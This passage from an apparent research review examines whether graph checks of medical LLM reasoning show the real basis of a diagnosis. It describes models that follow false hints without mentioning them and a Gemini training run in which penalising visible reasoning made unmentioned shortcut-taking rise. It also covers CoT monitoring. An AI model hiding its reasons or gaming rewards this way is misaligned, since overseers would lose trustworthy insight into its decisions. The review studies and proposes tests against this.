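A graph can also make answers worse. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built one graph about type 2 diabetes, one about Alzheimer's disease and one about both. They tested seven models on 100 questions derived from the joint graph, yet giving the models that graph lowered the scores of five of the seven. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score fell from 0.83 without a graph to between 0.62 and 0.67 with any of the graphs or combinations of them.

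The F1 score of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 0.96 to 0.71 with the diabetes graph. Its accuracy fell less, from 95% to 86%, so the F1 score makes the damage look worse than it was. Some models improved. Mixtral-8x7B's score rose from 0.80 to 0.89 with the Alzheimer's graph. That was the only graph that raised the average score across all the models and a second set of questions, and it did so by just 0.006. Combining graphs often added irrelevant facts that distracted the models.

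### Why these results don't rule out checking

These experiments measured whether extra facts changed a model's final answer, whereas a filter is meant to find bad steps the model has already written. A model may correctly answer that propranolol can trigger an asthma attack, but six turns into a long case, it may still suggest the drug for a patient's racing heart because it fails to account for her asthma, which was mentioned earlier. Giving the model that fact about propranolol at the start might not prevent the mistake, but checking the drug against her list of diseases could catch it.

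MedQA scores can't show how often this happens, because they depend only on the chosen answer, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru note. Du and colleagues provide some evidence that a graph can be more useful for checking than for prediction. PrimeKG's facts added nothing measurable when models predicted which patients would die, but the same kind of facts raised biomedical fact-checking scores by 0.063 to 0.420.

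The distraction that Anuyah and colleagues found is also less of a risk for a filter that only looks up triples, because the model never reads the retrieved facts. It can still happen if another language model reads those facts to judge the step, or if the program prompts the original model with them to rewrite the step.

If a model already knows nearly everything in a public graph, asking it to reread its own steps might catch many of the same errors. A fair test of the filter would compare it with that cheaper check.

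### Remedies and what they cost

A second graph can supply links that the first one lacks. Suppose each of two graphs supports 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and their errors are independent. Accepting claims that either graph supports would pass 84% of the true claims but also 19% of the false ones. Requiring support from both would pass 1% of the false claims but only 36% of the true ones. Real graphs often share sources, so adding a second one usually helps less than this. Developers also have to link every term to both graphs.

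FAITH already labels terms it can't match "unverifiable". A filter could extend this verdict to claims about nodes with few links, and treat a missing link as a warning only where the graph is well filled in. The filter would then not reject the yellow nail syndrome inference, but it would also leave many claims about rare diseases unchecked. Developers choosing training data would still have to decide which of the unchecked steps to keep, because these would include many of the rare cases as well as invented diseases.

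A graph can store the strength of the evidence for each link, so a filter can require stronger evidence for a drug than for a symptom. Hu and colleagues gave triples a confidence score based on how well they fitted the expected types and relations, how many models had extracted them, how many passages supported them and whether an expert had approved them. In a sample from the original guidelines, about 94% of the triples in the top-scoring group were correct, compared with 78% in the middle group.

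The scores were less reliable on the new edition. There, a strict filter kept 6,378 triples, of which about 3,155 were correct. A graded version kept 13,244, of which about 6,304 were correct. This doubled the number of correct triples but also raised the number of wrong ones from about 3,200 to 6,900. Strict filtering can also remove true triples, as ChronoMedKG probably did in many cases. It keeps a triple only if at least two models extracted it from the same document, which left 460,497 of 13 million.

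Developers can refer claims that the graph can't verify to a doctor, who can judge the whole inference, including the patient's age and how the findings fit together. If each of MedAction's 32,681 training examples contained five claims and a tenth of those were unverifiable, doctors would have about 16,300 to review. At one minute each, that would take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Developers could start with claims about dangerous drugs and with diagnoses that the filter is about to delete because of a single missing link. They could then add the approved claims to the graph, along with the conditions under which they hold, so that nobody has to review the same claim twice.

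## When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

A graph can confirm that a step is medically correct, but not that the step influenced the diagnosis. Suppose a model writes three steps about the woman with the cough: repeated chest infections are a sign of bronchiectasis, thick airway walls are another, and a CT scan can confirm the disease. All three pass the check. A developer then deletes the steps and makes the model answer immediately, and it still diagnoses bronchiectasis.

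The real cause of the model's answer might be a referral letter in which another doctor suggested bronchiectasis. If deleting that suggestion changes the answer to asthma, the suggestion produced the diagnosis, even though the trace never mentions it. If the other doctor had been wrong, the model might have written equally tidy steps in support of the wrong disease.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning is what actually led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break it into four conditions:

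- Changing a step can change the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasons and not on others.
- The trace includes every important cause of the conclusion.
- The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

A trace can meet these conditions without recording every calculation inside the model. The trace about the woman with the cough fails the first three. Checking a trace against a graph tests only part of the fourth.

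### Hiding one piece of evidence at a time

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model answered and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages in the question, one at a time, and had the model answer again each time. Only about a tenth of these removals changed the answer.

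A second experiment added a false hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is B", and tested whether the model's explanation mentioned it.

| % | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the full question | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Correct with one quotation blanked out | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Chose the answer in a false hint | 74 | 80 | 85 |
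| Mentioned the false hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it removes from the question only the details that a step cites. In the paper's example, a baby has "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers blank out those words, the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays with bacterial infections, so a careful doctor would give the same diagnosis both times.

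Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing evidence helped more often than it harmed, but they compare rates with very different bases. Removing evidence corrected GPT-5's wrong answers 31% of the time, but there were only eight of them. It spoiled the 92 correct answers 5% of the time. That works out at about 2.5 questions gained and 4.6 lost, which fits the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%.

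The hint experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could look for it in the explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it just as often when it did. The test can still overstate the problem, a caution Barez and colleagues attribute to Zaman and Srivastava. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, and a program searched them for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed a subtle acknowledgement.

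### Changing the question and the trace

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 answers. Most of the models were small and open, and the three closed ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some edits changed a clinical detail in the question. When "acute mountain sickness" was changed to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug as before. Other edits reversed a finding, so that a patient no longer had a fever, or changed the patient's age or sex.

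In 72.9% of cases across the 11 open models, the trace didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model may also consider a new detail, decide it doesn't matter and leave it out of the trace.

The more informative cases are those where the answer changed, which happened about 19.5% of the time, judging from the published shares. The trace mentioned the new detail in only about one in seven of these cases (2.9 of the 19.5 percentage points). In one case, a patient seemed to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and changing only the demographic details switched the model's answer to a non-urgent one. Checking the new trace against a knowledge graph could still find every claim correct.

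Xu and colleagues also cut the traces short, deleted or reordered steps, or swapped a decisive word, and then had the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. However, the model still had the question, so it could work out the answer again. In a third test, nine open models did about as well without writing any reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

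Training a model to reason at length didn't reliably help. HuatuoGPT-o1, which was trained this way for medicine, ignored the edit in both its trace and its answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B. A version of DeepSeek-R1 did better, at 51%.

### Do correct answers have less faithful explanations?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. When they removed these concepts from the question one at a time, only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. They see this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

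Chance could explain part of this difference. Models gave less consistent answers to the questions on which they scored as more faithful (a correlation of −0.466). If a model gives its usual answer to a question in seven runs out of ten, two runs will disagree at least 42% of the time, even when no concept is removed. If the removal test used the same random sampling, such a question would score higher than the average for incorrect answers even if no concept affected the answer. Models are also more likely to be wrong when they are unsure.

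In one of the paper's worked examples, a model cites DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and the test counts it as a real cause of the answer because the answer changed when it was removed from the question. But the syndrome was the model's own conclusion, and the printed summary of the case doesn't mention it. If the full question doesn't either, there was nothing to remove, and the answer changed by chance. Repeating each unedited question would measure how often answers change by chance, and subtracting that rate would correct for this.

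Question difficulty also matters. An easy question often has several clues that point to the same disease, so removing one makes no difference. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores on harder questions, but the hardest group had only 23 questions.

Symptoms changed the answer least often of any type of concept, at 19.2% compared with 31.8% for anatomy. Claims about symptoms are also among those a graph supports best, so the steps a filter checks most reliably may be among those that individually affect the answer least.

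### What these tests can miss

A test that hides one reasoning step at a time can miss steps that matter only in combination. The woman's repeated infections, X-ray and CT scan all point to bronchiectasis. Hiding any one of them leaves two good reasons for the diagnosis, so all three get a score of zero, but hiding all three might change the answer to asthma. Afolabi and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

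A step can also be faithful without affecting the diagnosis. Suppose the model already ranks bronchiectasis above pneumonia when it writes that the woman's lack of fever counts against pneumonia. That sentence may accurately describe what the model did, but removing it wouldn't change the diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues call a reasoning trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the final answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because an unfaithful trace also misdescribes what did drive the answer. A decorative trace can still help a reader check the answer.

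All three studies used multiple-choice questions. In a diagnosis over several turns, however, part of the trace affects the outcome by design. If the model doesn't write an order for a CT scan, it never receives the result. Its stated reason for the order could still have no effect on the decision, since it might order a CT scan for every patient with a long-lasting cough.

The usual benchmarks don't fill this gap. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found only one clinical study that removed evidence to test whether the stated reasoning mattered, and it too used multiple-choice questions. They point out that MedR-Bench compares a model's reasoning with reference reasoning but doesn't test whether the steps caused the answer. So MedAction's gains on that benchmark aren't evidence that its models became more faithful.

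### What this means for a finished answer

When a program screens a finished answer and finds no errors in the written reasoning, this is only weak evidence that the model used that reasoning to reach its diagnosis. The check can confirm that thick airway walls are a sign of bronchiectasis, but not whether the model would have noticed if the X-ray had been normal. To find out, the hospital could run the case again without the referral letter, or with the X-ray result reversed, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

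Checking the facts is still useful, especially to patients. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. On a five-point scale, the doctors rated medical accuracy at 4.03 for GPT-5 and 3.65 for Claude, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness almost the same for both, at 3.98 and 3.91. A warning about a false claim could help readers who can't spot it themselves.

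Filtering can also penalise an answer for a step that did not contribute to it. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes down a wrong intermediate result and then uses the right one without comment. If a model mentions a rash as a sign of bronchiectasis but bases its diagnosis on the CT scan, checking against the graph correctly rejects the claim about the rash, but withholding the whole answer would lose a correct diagnosis.

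Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning. It classified 14 of the 35 medical papers as depending on the trace being a true account of how the model works. For the systems in those papers, checking the trace's facts against a graph can't replace testing whether the trace is faithful.

### What it means for training data

Faithfulness matters less when developers choose training examples, because a model learns from the text, whatever caused the original answers. For example, a large model might recognise bronchiectasis at once and add a sensible explanation afterwards. A smaller model that can't recognise the disease so easily may still learn from the explanation that repeated infections call for a CT scan.

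GPT-4o already had each answer when it wrote the explanations in *MedReason*, so the explanations can't have produced the answers, though they were still useful as training data.

The smaller model may also learn to write sound reasons that have no effect on its own answers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises a similar concern about AI models in general. If developers use misleading traces as a starting point for new models, those models could partly inherit the habit.

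A graph filter could make this worse by selecting misleading traces as training examples. Suppose a model guesses bronchiectasis because published cases tend to involve unusual diseases. One trace includes that reason, while another gives textbook reasons instead. The graph supports only the textbook reasons, so the filter would keep the trace that gives the less accurate account of how the model reached its answer. None of the three medical studies trained a model on filtered traces, so how often this happens is unknown.

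### Rewarding clean traces

Reinforcement learning shapes the text more strongly, because it rewards the model's own writing and does so many times. A reward for steps the knowledge graph supports can rise because the reasoning behind the answer improves, or because the text improves while the model keeps guessing as before. If the text has little influence on the answer, improving only the text does not lower accuracy.

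An accident at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can omit what produced its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

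Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

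This was a small run, not part of any model that Google released, and it involved neither medicine nor a knowledge graph. It also penalized mentions of shortcuts rather than rewarding medically supported claims. But a graph reward could have a similar effect if it taught a model to leave out the referral letter and write only about infections and airway walls.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of pressure matters. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had a second model check the reasoning for shortcuts and made the result part of the reward. With light training, this produced more capable and better-behaved models. OpenAI also investigated cases where it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and presented evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally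 grading CoT during RL”*.

The risk also depends on what the graph reward measures. MedCEG is more exposed because its reward scores the written reasoning directly. MedAction's DTC-gated reward doesn't directly score the explanations, but it uses the leading diagnosis, which the model also writes. If diagnoses are steadier after training with that reward, the reasoning could be steadier, or only the written list of diagnoses. Models have already learned to exploit rewards for similar-sounding diagnoses, so developers can't assume that the reasoning became steadier.

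### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could train copies of one model on the same cases with three different rewards. The first would reward only the correct diagnosis. The second would also reward reasoning steps that the knowledge graph supports. The third would match the second, including the size of the added reward, but use a graph with shuffled links to show whether any effect comes from the medical content or just from grading the text. Each version would need several separate training runs.

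Before and after training, the researchers would put a false suggestion into some test cases, such as a referral letter that names the wrong disease. They would count how often the model adopted the suggestion and how often its trace showed that it had done so. They would also reverse several findings at once, because removing one finding at a time misses their combined effects. Finally, they would rerun unedited cases to measure how often the answer changed by chance.

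If the graph reward produced more supported steps than the outcome-only reward but also more silent use of the false letter, it would have taught the model to hide its reasons. If supported steps increased and silent use did not, the reward would be safer than Google's accident suggests. About 45 answers per model that followed the false letter would usually be enough to detect a rise as large as Google's, from 11% to 36%. Detecting a rise of only five percentage points would take about 750 per model.
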